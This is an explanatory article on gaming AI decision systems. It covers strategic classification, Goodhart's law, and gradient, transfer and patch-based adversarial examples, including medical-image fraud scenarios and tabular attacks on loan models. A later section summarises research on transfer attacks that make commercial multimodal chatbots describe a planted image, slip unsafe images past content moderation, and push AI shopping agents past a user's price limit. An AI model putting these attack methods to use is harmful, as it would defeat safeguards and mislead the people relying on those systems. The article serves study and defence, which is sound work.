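# How AI decision systems are gamed: adversarial examples, strategic classification and the cost of robustness

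## What does it mean to game an AI decision system?

An AI decision system sorts cases, such as loan applications, emails or job candidates, by a rule that a computer has derived from past examples. People game the system when they change what it measures about them to get a better decision, without changing the quality its owner cares about. For example, spammers pad advertisements with harmless words. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a paper on learning systems that face an opponent, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that one huge transaction triggers an alarm and switch to many small ones.

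### From past cases to a decision

A spam filter is a simple example that has all the parts of an AI decision system. Its developer starts with old emails that someone has labeled as spam or legitimate, and describes each one by its features, which are measured properties such as whether a certain word occurs in it. A training algorithm then searches for the rule with the smallest loss, a number that grows as the rule's answers depart from the labels. The resulting rule, called a classifier, computes a score from a new email's features and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the email is spam.

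The arithmetic is easy to follow in naive Bayes, the method that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, chose for their study of spam. Training here is mere counting. For each word the computer compares how often it turns up in spam and in legitimate mail, and the score adds up the results on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

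Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and only the words an email contains count toward its score. A word that occurs in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail adds log 20, or about 3.0. A word that occurs in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail subtracts about 2.3. An advertisement with both words scores 0.7 and, with the threshold at zero, goes to the junk folder. Adding a word that is five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam lowers the score by about 1.6, so the advertisement reaches the inbox while still selling the same thing.

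The threshold is a separate choice. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, it follows from how bad each kind of mistake is for the owner, so an owner who minds losing real mail more than seeing spam sets it higher.

There are two gaps between what the owner wants and what the classifier does. The first is between the true goal, meaning what the decision should track, and the label. A lender wants to know who will repay, but it has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted. The second is between the label and what the model learned from it. A naive Bayes spam filter gives weight to any word that was associated with spam in past mail, and it treats each word as independent evidence, even though the words in a real sentence depend on one another. A rule can fit its labels well and still rely on features that anyone can quickly change.

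A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the true goal. Neth gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, including test scores as a proxy for education and step counts as a proxy for health.

### The household full of books

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with a school that wants to predict which applicants will do well. One strong predictor is the number of books in the parents' home. The evidence comes from *Family scholarly culture and educational success* (Evans, Kelley and colleagues, 2010), which pooled national surveys from 27 countries, with over 70,000 cases. The surveys asked people roughly how many books were in their home when they were 14, with answers from none to 1,000 or more. People from homes with many books had about three more years of schooling than people from bookless homes, after controlling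 for their parents' education, occupation and class. That is twice the advantage of having a professional rather than an unskilled father.

An admissions office that trained a classifier on such data might well give the book count a lot of weight. But books are cheap, and as Hardt and colleagues point out, parents who knew about the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads. They admit that the example is stylised, but it illustrates both gaps.

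Evans and colleagues put educational success in their title, but the label behind their headline figure is years of schooling, and a school that wants able or curious students wants something different from either. The number of books at home predicts schooling because of what usually accompanies it. Evans and colleagues favour the explanation that a home library goes with reading, talk and vocabulary that help a child in class, partly because the advantage appeared under both communism and capitalism. They considered whether a family might own books without that way of life, for instance by inheriting them from an aunt, and thought it unlikely. Among Australian parents with 100 or more books, only 2% never read, and the correlation between owning books and reading was 0.64. But the people surveyed had nothing at stake in their answers. An admissions rule based on the number of books would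 give families a reason they didn't have before to own books without reading them.

The number of books given to the classifier is also only a reported one. Engzell (2021), in *What Do Books in the Home Proxy For?*, compared students' reports with their parents' and concluded that low achievers have fewer books and underestimate how many they have, which inflates the apparent link between books and achievement. A later analysis of more than 250,000 fourth-grade students in 47 countries, *Higher-achieving children are better at estimating the number of books at home*, disputes part of that account, so the size of the distortion remains uncertain. For an admissions office, the more pressing problem is that a parent can raise the reported number without buying any books.

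### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, in a discussion of monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Later writers turned this into the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Hardt and colleagues read it as suggesting that a classifier open to public scrutiny loses all its accuracy, and they tried to design classifiers that keep more of it.

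It is too strong as a law, as a toy case from Neth shows. Suppose the true goal is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero, and limited resources impose $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best reachable point has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If we maximise only happiness, because beauty is hard to measure, we end with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. Whether the proxy does harm depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected quantity can fall.

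Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which the link between proxy and goal gives out.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so whoever picks the highest scores also picks lucky errors. If luck in an exam varies as much as ability does, and both follow a normal curve, the ability of high scorers lies on average only halfway between the mean and their score.
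- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relation fails. A wind gauge may read too low in gales beyond its design limits, and measured speed then predicts damage differently.
- Causal: the owner's own intervention breaks the link. A school that writes higher marks into its records raises the marks and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with other aims, breaks it. In a much-told and possibly untrue story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill.

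Gaming a decision system is the adversarial variant. The other three still matter because an agent can bring about any of them on purpose. A parent who fills the attic with books raises the measure directly without changing the child's reading, just as the school does with its marks. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's goal under a reward as the sum of its old goal and the owner's metric. Parents who never thought about how many books they own start to care about the number and look for an easy way to raise it.

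Some agents can game a system without such a reward if they know in advance how it will respond. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives the example of electricity markets that set prices using an optimisation procedure with known criteria. An owner of power plants or lines can time maintenance to move those prices in its favour, as the American energy company Enron legally did.

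Retraining on fresh data helps less than one might hope. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for concept drift, the gradual change of data over time, do not account for changes that depend on the classifier. Gaming causes such changes, so each new rule can prompt new behaviour.

### Goal, knowledge, power and cost

Security researchers describe an attacker before they judge a defence. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014) models the adversary by goal, knowledge and capability, and much the same description fits an ordinary person gaming a decision system. A full account also needs to include what the adversary gives up to make each change, which Dalvi and colleagues had included in their model in 2004.

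An attacker may want a system to make any error or to make one particular decision. The difference matters when the system has many possible answers. Someone who wants a driverless car to misread a stop sign may accept any other reading, or may want the car to see a speed-limit sign. The distinction doesn't arise for a loan applicant, who can aim only for approval.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the usual terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. The white-box case is a strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst that could happen.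 Most applicants are near the black-box end, but they still have ways to game a system. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, criticized earlier work for assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge, and studied how an attacker could learn just enough about a classifier to defeat it. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features much as naive Bayes does, and demonstrated them on spam data. Hardt and colleagues distrust secrecy as a protection for similar reasons, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

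An attacker's power depends on what they can change and when. During training, an attacker who controls some of the examples can corrupt the rule, which researchers call poisoning. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), describes such an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends messages full of dictionary words, and once the filter has trained on them, every word in the dictionary has a higher spam score, so legitimate mail starts to look like spam. The parent with the attic acts after the rule is set and can change only the family's own input. Attacks at this stage are called evasion. Analysts limit them either by setting a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker can make, or by allowing any change but attaching a penalty to it.

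Dalvi and colleagues take the second course. Changing a feature costs the spammer something, if only because an advertisement with enough alterations no longer sells the product. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain from delivery. Lowd and Meek use a simple price list for this:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

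Here $x^a$ is the input the attacker would ideally send and $a_i$ is the price of moving feature $i$ by one unit.

These prices limit which messages a spammer will alter. The best rate available to the spammer is that of the single change that lowers the score most per unit of cost. If spending the full value of delivery at that rate wouldn't bring the score down to the threshold, altering the message isn't worthwhile. For example, if delivery is worth 5, the best rate is one point per unit of cost, and the message scores 6 points too high, the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model leaves the message unchanged. The same ratio explains the problem with counting books, a feature that carries a lot of weight and costs very little to change.

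Attackers also differ in what they want from the system as a whole. A saboteur wants it to fail, and gains, for example, by poisoning a mail filter until its users switch it off. A strategic agent wants a favourable decision, weighs it against what it would take to get it, and has no stake in whether the system works for anyone else. Hardt and colleagues stress that the interests of owner and agent can coincide, since a good college and a good student both gain from an admission. They therefore set aside the early spam models, which treat the interaction as a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

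In the 2004 spam-filtering model by Dalvi and colleagues, the filter and the spammer have separate payoffs, and the spammer bears costs that bring the filter no benefit, so the game is not zero-sum. The important difference from college admissions is that only malicious senders alter their messages, while innocent mail stays as it was. Deserving college applicants adapt too, so a rule that treats every sign of effort as an attack will turn some of them away.

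### From spam filters to two research traditions

Spam detectors were among the first security tools to use machine learning and so, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, among the first to be attacked. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one learning filter could be used to find words that, when added to spam, would get it past another. By that August, when Dalvi and colleagues published their paper, spammers were already adding harmless words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation, then finding new tricks as filter developers caught up. Dalvi and colleagues proposed working out the spammer's best response to an ordinary filter, then building a filter that anticipates it. In experiments, this could do far better than the standard method, but it required each side to know the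 other's costs, which they thought unlikely in practice.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces the first adversarial attacks on machine learning to work on spam in 2004 and lists a string of specialist workshops from 2007 onwards. Many accounts start in 2014, when work by Christian Szegedy and others on fooling deep neural networks drew wide attention, but *Wild Patterns* calls that date a misconception.

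Two lines of research study how AI decision systems are gamed. One studies adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a model decides wrongly. It typically assumes a hostile attacker who can make any change within a fixed limit without effort or expense, but none beyond it. The other is strategic classification, studied by Hardt and colleagues, which assumes a population of applicants for whom different changes take different amounts of effort or money. It judges a rule by its accuracy after applicants have made whatever changes are worthwhile to them, using their original features to determine who deserved to be accepted.

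## How can a tiny change to an input force a chosen decision?

A developer trains a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how much each input counts, until the loss on labelled examples is small. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the loss is large. Most methods for finding adversarial examples are versions of this.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

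Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as a search for the most damaging change $\delta$ within a set $S$ of permitted changes:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. For images, $S$ usually contains every change $\delta$ that moves no pixel by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a budget of 0.02 lets the attacker brighten or darken each pixel by up to 2% of the range. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

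Maximising the loss on the correct label leads to some wrong answer. An attacker who wants one particular label $t$ minimises the loss on that label instead:

$$\min_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$$

When a rule has only two outcomes, as in a loan decision, the two problems are the same.

In another version of the problem, the attacker has no fixed limit and looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. This is close to the spammer's problem in Dalvi and colleagues' model. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) gives one definition that covers both versions and allows any other constraint on what the attacker may do. Most image research uses only the limit on pixel changes, but the other constraints matter more for a loan application or an insurance claim.

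### Following the gradient

The attacker uses the gradient to find which way to move each input. The gradient lists, for each input, how fast the loss rises as that input increases while the others stay fixed. Software for training neural networks can compute the whole list in one backward pass through the network, because training uses the same calculation for the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

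$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Every input moves by the full budget, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. The method ignores the size of each gradient value because every input is allowed to move equally far, and moving even one with a weak influence helps. An attacker who wants a particular label computes the gradient of the loss on that label and moves each input in the opposite direction.

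A simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%. A budget of 0.25, which allows each pixel to change by up to a quarter of its range, raised the error rate to 99%. That change isn't tiny, but people can still read the digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. The budget can be much smaller for a photograph. A budget of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier.

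A single step relies on the gradient at the original input, which may be a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any input outside the budget back to its edge. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. Forty steps in one direction would move a pixel 0.4 from its original value, so the projection limits the change to 0.3.

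A one-step attack is often enough against an ordinary network. It cut one digit classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Extra steps make more difference against a network trained on altered inputs. One digit classifier trained this way was 95.6% accurate under a one-step attack, but only 89.3% accurate when the attacker took 100 steps and tried 20 random starting points. The accuracy of a similarly trained network that sorted small colour photographs was 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after 20.

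These steps may not find the worst possible change, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high, so an attacker can choose among many different alterations that work about equally well. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better, though they couldn't rule out a few isolated higher peaks.

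### Ten thousand small pushes

In a linear model, changes too small to notice can add up. For example, a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels gives the model 10,000 inputs. The model multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and sums the results. The attacker moves each input by 0.02.

If each move follows the sign of its weight, every one of them raises the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, and the total is

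$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

If the attacker picks the signs by tossing a coin, most of the pushes cancel out. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.02$$

Both images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but one changes the score a hundred times as much as the other.

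A shift of 2 is large if the model's scores are typically about 1 in size, as they are when the inputs are about 1 in size and their signs are unrelated to the weights. Suppose the model converts its score into a probability with the standard logistic formula. An input with a score of −1 then gets a 27% probability of belonging to the class. The aligned changes raise its score to 1 and the probability to 73%, while the random ones typically move the probability by less than half a percentage point.

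This explains why a model that copes well with random noise can still be fooled by an attacker. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, only very strong random noise fools most neural networks used in practice, even though some tiny change will fool them on virtually any input. Testing a system with random disturbances therefore tells a developer little about how it will handle deliberate ones. The sum also explains why the changes look meaningless. For the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, the best attack is exactly the pattern of the weights' signs, which Goodfellow and colleagues remark a person wouldn't readily connect with either digit.

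The example assumes that the weights stay the same size however many inputs there are. If they shrank in proportion to the number of inputs, a bigger image would give the attacker no advantage. The example also assumes that the same linear model applies to every input, whereas many deep networks divide the input space into a huge number of regions and behave like a different linear model in each. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nevertheless close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

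*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account by tracing the straight line from an image to its altered version. Under that account, both images should lie in the same linear region, but they didn't, and the line between them crossed more regions than lines in random directions did. Mądry and colleagues also found that the larger the allowed change, the less the successful changes resembled the gradient at the original input, and some pointed against it. The linear sum shows how small changes can have a large effect, but researchers still disagree about why deep networks are so vulnerable to them.

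### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute the gradient, and companies usually keep the weights of their commercial systems private. In a method called transfer, the attacker can instead attack a substitute model whose weights they do have, then send the resulting input to the real target.

Papernot (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked a neural network run by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, by building a substitute for it. Papernot sent the network artificial inputs, recorded the label it gave to each, and trained a local network on the results. MetaMind's network then misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the local one. The same approach succeeded 96.19% of the time against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% of the time against one hosted by Google. *Transferability in Machine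 Learning* (2016) extended the approach to substitutes of a different type from the target, so an attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model a company uses.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that transfer works because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, and because a change only has to point in roughly the right direction. They compared a deep network with a shallow, nearly linear network and a third, much less linear model on altered digits. When the deep and shallow networks were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the third model were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

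Making an unseen model give one chosen answer is harder than making it give any wrong answer, especially if its developers trained it on a large collection of images, as *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out. But by 2026, attackers could often do this with leading commercial models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered one picture so that a chatbot would describe a different one. As substitutes for the chatbots' models, they used four versions of CLIP, an openly available model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers, so that similar content gets similar numbers. They used projected gradient steps to bring the numbers for the altered picture close to those for the target picture. In tests on 100 pairs of pictures, with changes limited to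 16 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255, they succeeded 60% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a limit of 4, none of the transfer attacks they tried worked well on the two GPT models.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report an average success rate of 77.1% across ten commercial models, using images made without querying those models. They also got unsafe images past content moderation, which is a real accept-or-reject decision. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably prevent the attacks. Zhao and colleagues found a possible reason when they tested o3, an OpenAI model that reasons about images. It sometimes detected strange marks in a picture but still described the content the attacker had planted.

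These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a success. For Zhao and colleagues' main figures, a language model judged whether each answer matched the target picture. When they required an answer to match all the keywords that people had attached to the target, the rate fell to 20% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. An earlier method, M-Attack, succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 29.1% of cases in Nie and colleagues' tests. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) used a strict threshold for success and reported a rate of 2.1% for M-Attack, though the two tests may have differed in other ways. The new method in that paper reached 17.7%.

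The choice of substitutes also matters. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) uses altered images to make AI shopping agents exceed a user's price limit. Attacks made with one substitute worked on GPT-4o about 13% or 16% of the time, depending on the substitute. Using both together raised this to 41%, but adding two more raised it only to 45%. The attack also exploited properties specific to CLIP, succeeding about 82% of the time on a CLIP image encoder and only 39% on one of a different design.

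An attacker can also query the target directly instead of using a substitute. If the system returns a score, the attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly changing each value in the input, one at a time, and seeing how the score changes. For the image with 10,000 pixels, this takes 10,001 queries for a single step, so later methods save queries by changing many values at once. If the system returns only a decision, the attacker can use Boundary Attack, which starts from an input that already gets the decision the attacker wants and moves it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve that decision.

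### Medical images and billing

In the United States a doctor's payment often depends on diagnosis codes, and some providers "upcode", or choose the codes that pay the most. Insurers spend millions of dollars catching them. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) expected insurers to start asking that an algorithm confirm certain diagnoses before they paid. A dermatologist who wanted to bill for unnecessary surgery would then have a reason to alter the photographs the algorithm reads.

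To test this, they trained three classifiers on public data, modelled on the best published systems. One looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, another for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the third for melanoma in photographs of skin. They then ran projected gradient descent for 20 steps with a budget of 0.02. For the transfer attacks, their substitute was a separately trained network of the same design. The table shows the share of images each classifier got right.

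| Images | Unaltered | Attack with full access | Attack by transfer | Transferred patch | Ordinary patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% | 3.9% | 78.5% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% | 9.7% | 92.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 1.37% | 67.5% |

The transfer results assume that the attacker can guess the network's design. Finlayson and colleagues thought this was realistic in medicine, where nearly all successful published systems adapted one of a few standard networks.

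Sending in a picture of somebody else's melanoma might be simpler than altering an image, but an insurer could check for this. Medical images can identify a patient almost as well as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or with everything the same doctor has submitted. An altered image of the right patient would pass both checks. Insurers can also have an incentive to alter images. An insurer obliged to cover surgery for every confirmed case of eye disease could save money by altering the images of mild cases so that the model missed them.

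*Jekyll* (2021), a later study of medical fraud, points out that radiologists still look at the images, and an X-ray altered to make a model report disease looks healthy to them. Finlayson and colleagues had partly answered this objection by arguing that a fraudster would choose borderline cases, where specialists disagree anyway. They also noted that in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the first image-reading system to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. *Jekyll* instead used generative models, which can produce realistic images, to attack diagnosis from X-rays and retinal photographs.

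Finlayson and colleagues presented their fraud cases as hypothetical. In 2021, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* still discussed insurance fraud and favourable trial results as possible motives, and its findings cover a single diagnosis model. Researchers have shown that such models are easy to fool in the laboratory, but that doesn't establish how often anyone has fooled one for money.

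### Patches, signs and cameras

The attacks that alter every pixel require access to the image file after the camera has produced it. Someone without that access can change what the camera sees, but can't control the exact angle, distance or lighting, and a small rotation may be enough to spoil a pattern calculated for one particular image. The usual solution is to look for a pattern that works on average. The adversarial patches in Finlayson and colleagues' experiment come from this calculation:

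$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log P\left(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t)\right)\right]$$

The function $A$ pastes the patch $p$ into an image $x$ at location $l$, after turning and resizing it according to $t$. The attacker looks for the patch that makes the desired label $\hat y$ most likely on average over many images, places and angles. A single patch then works on almost any picture. The patch is plainly visible, but it does more than cover part of the image. When Finlayson and colleagues instead pasted in pieces of real images that the model associated strongly with the desired label, the classifiers still got between 67.5% and 92.1% right. They suggested that an eye doctor could, without altering any image files, fix an adversarial patch to the camera lens and make every patient appear to have the disease.

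Averaging over viewpoints has also worked for solid objects. Researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle that a Google image classifier classified as a rifle from many angles. Sometimes a cruder change is enough. The security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign, which made a camera system in older Teslas misread the sign and the car go 50 miles per hour over the limit.

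These attacks are also harder to carry out on a driverless car because its view changes constantly as it moves. Medical images are easier targets in this respect because hospitals take them in standard positions and with standard exposure. An attacker on the road also has easier options. Nick Frosst, a researcher at Google Brain, remarked that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can take the sign down.

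### Records that have to make sense

Decisions about credit, fraud and benefits mostly depend on tables of facts, where the attacker can't set each input freely. Suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's monthly income, monthly debt payments and the ratio of payments to income. An applicant who earns $4,000 and pays $1,600 has a ratio of 0.40. If each input can change by up to 5%, the gradient sign method changes them independently, raising the income to $4,200, lowering the payments to $1,520 and lowering the ratio to 0.38. But $1,520 divided by $4,200 is 0.36, so a simple check would reject the record as inconsistent.

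An attacker can avoid this by changing only the income and the payments and recalculating the ratio, which in this case improves the result. Other links between fields work against the applicant. If someone whose only credit card is six years old opens a second with the same limit, the share of available credit in use halves, which a lender may like, but the average age of the accounts also drops from six years to three, which may count against the applicant. An attack on such a model has to use only changes an applicant could really make and add up all their effects.

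Tables also have far fewer columns than images have pixels, which weakens the attack from the linear example. In a model with 20 inputs, each weight must rise from 0.01 to about 0.22 to keep typical scores as large as before. Moving every input by 0.02 in the best direction then shifts the score by only about 0.09, instead of 2. Gaming a loan model therefore usually takes a noticeable change to a few important facts. This is closer to the spammer's problem of choosing words, where what each change requires of the attacker matters as much as its effect.

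Many input fields can't be changed by small amounts. An applicant either owns a home or doesn't, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps and has to search among whole, valid records instead. Medical billing already involves this kind of search. Finlayson and colleagues regard upcoding as arguably an attack on the insurer's payment algorithm, because it often means looking for subtle combinations of codes that pay more. Each code may be true on its own, so checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Attacks on malware detectors are similarly restricted because the altered program still has to run. One method, GAMMA, adds harmless content to a malicious Windows program. It uses a genetic algorithm, a form of trial and error that combines the best attempts so far, to get past the detector with as little added content as possible.

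If a system returns a score, estimating one gradient for a model with 20 numerical inputs takes only 21 queries. But a lender may give only a yes or a no, and 21 nearly identical applications from one person would look suspicious. Transfer avoids this problem because an applicant can work out changes on a substitute model without sending the lender anything. Even public advice on how to raise a credit score can serve as a crude substitute.

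## Why do accurate models have this weakness?

An image classifier that gets 95% of new photographs right can get all of them wrong after an attacker makes changes too small to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that this weakness has the same source as the accuracy. Photographs contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. Many researchers had treated the weakness as an oddity caused by the huge number of inputs or by accidents in the training data.

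### Patterns that predict well and reverse easily

For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is any number that a computer can calculate from an input, such as how furry the animal in a picture looks. They rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and write the label $y$ as +1 or −1. A feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

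It is robust if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ in the permitted set $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can turn its average agreement with the label into disagreement.

Suppose a classifier tells cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two independent measurements, each normally distributed within each class. The coarse measurement averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint one averages only 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so the two classes overlap less. After rescaling, the coarse measurement has a usefulness of 0.71 and the faint one 0.89. If an attacker can move each measurement by 0.2, the coarse measurement's usefulness falls to 0.57 and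 the faint one's to −0.89.

The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, so the coarse measurement gets a weight of 1 and the faint one gets 40. This rule is right 98.7% of the time on unaltered animals and about 8% of the time under attack. A rule that used only the coarse measurement would be right 84% of the time on unaltered animals and 79% of the time under attack.

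The attacker's budget of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the coarse measurement and four standard deviations in the faint one. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for two normally distributed classes, that a model's vulnerability comes from this kind of mismatch between the distance measure that defines the attacker's budget and the natural variation in the data.

The loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but a training algorithm treats these like any other pattern that goes with the label. This adds to the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, which shows how thousands of small changes to an input add up but not why training gives so much weight to patterns that such changes can reverse.

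### Filtering the training pictures

Ilyas and colleagues used one network to filter the training data for another, because nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The filter network had been trained on images altered to cause the largest errors, a method called adversarial training, so it should have learned to ignore most non-robust features.

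For each training photograph, they picked a second one at random. They adjusted the second photograph's pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same values as the first in the filter network's last layer before the decision. They gave the adjusted photograph the first one's label. Since they had picked the second photograph without regard to that label, whatever remained of it shouldn't help predict the label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted photographs in the ordinary way and tested it on normal ones.

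| How the network was trained | Unaltered | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered by the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

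Here an attack can change the whole image by at most 0.25, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in one photograph, each number changes by about 0.0045, slightly more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

Ordinary training therefore produced a network with 48% robust accuracy instead of 4%, only because the training pictures were different. The last row of the table shows that the filtering process itself wasn't the cause. The result also held when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the pictures weren't simply encoding the filter's weights. But the new network was far less robust than the filter, and researchers have disagreed about what that gap means.

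### Pictures with the wrong labels

In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the fragile patterns. They chose a different label for each training photograph, altered the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label, and stored it under the new label. A person would see ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog marked as a frog.

The researchers made one version with labels chosen at random and another with each label shifted to the next class on the list. They trained new networks on each version and tested them on unaltered photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10% right, the networks got 63.3% after training on random labels and 43.7% after training on shifted labels. On a larger set of ImageNet photographs in nine classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

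In the random version, the alteration may add a trace of something visible that fits the new label, and Gabriel Goh found that a network could get a small amount of accuracy from such traces. The shifted version is the better test because a network that learned from what people see would call every dog a frog and score close to zero.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the alterations with an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. The new network then gave the correct label only 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, compared with 43.7% and 16.2% when the alterations came from an ordinary network. So attacking an ordinary network had added real information about dogs and frogs to the pictures, in a form people can't see.

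This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples come from overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training sample. A second network wouldn't have learned to recognise new photographs from such patterns.

### Faults of one particular model

Ilyas and colleagues didn't claim that every adversarial example works this way. In a 2019 reply to them, Preetum Nakkiran built some that apparently don't. His attack pushed one network towards the wrong label while keeping a group of separately trained copies on the right one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both kinds of experiment on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples got 62.0% of normal photographs right when the labels were random and 33.4% when they were shifted. Networks trained on examples built Nakkiran's way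 got 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing.

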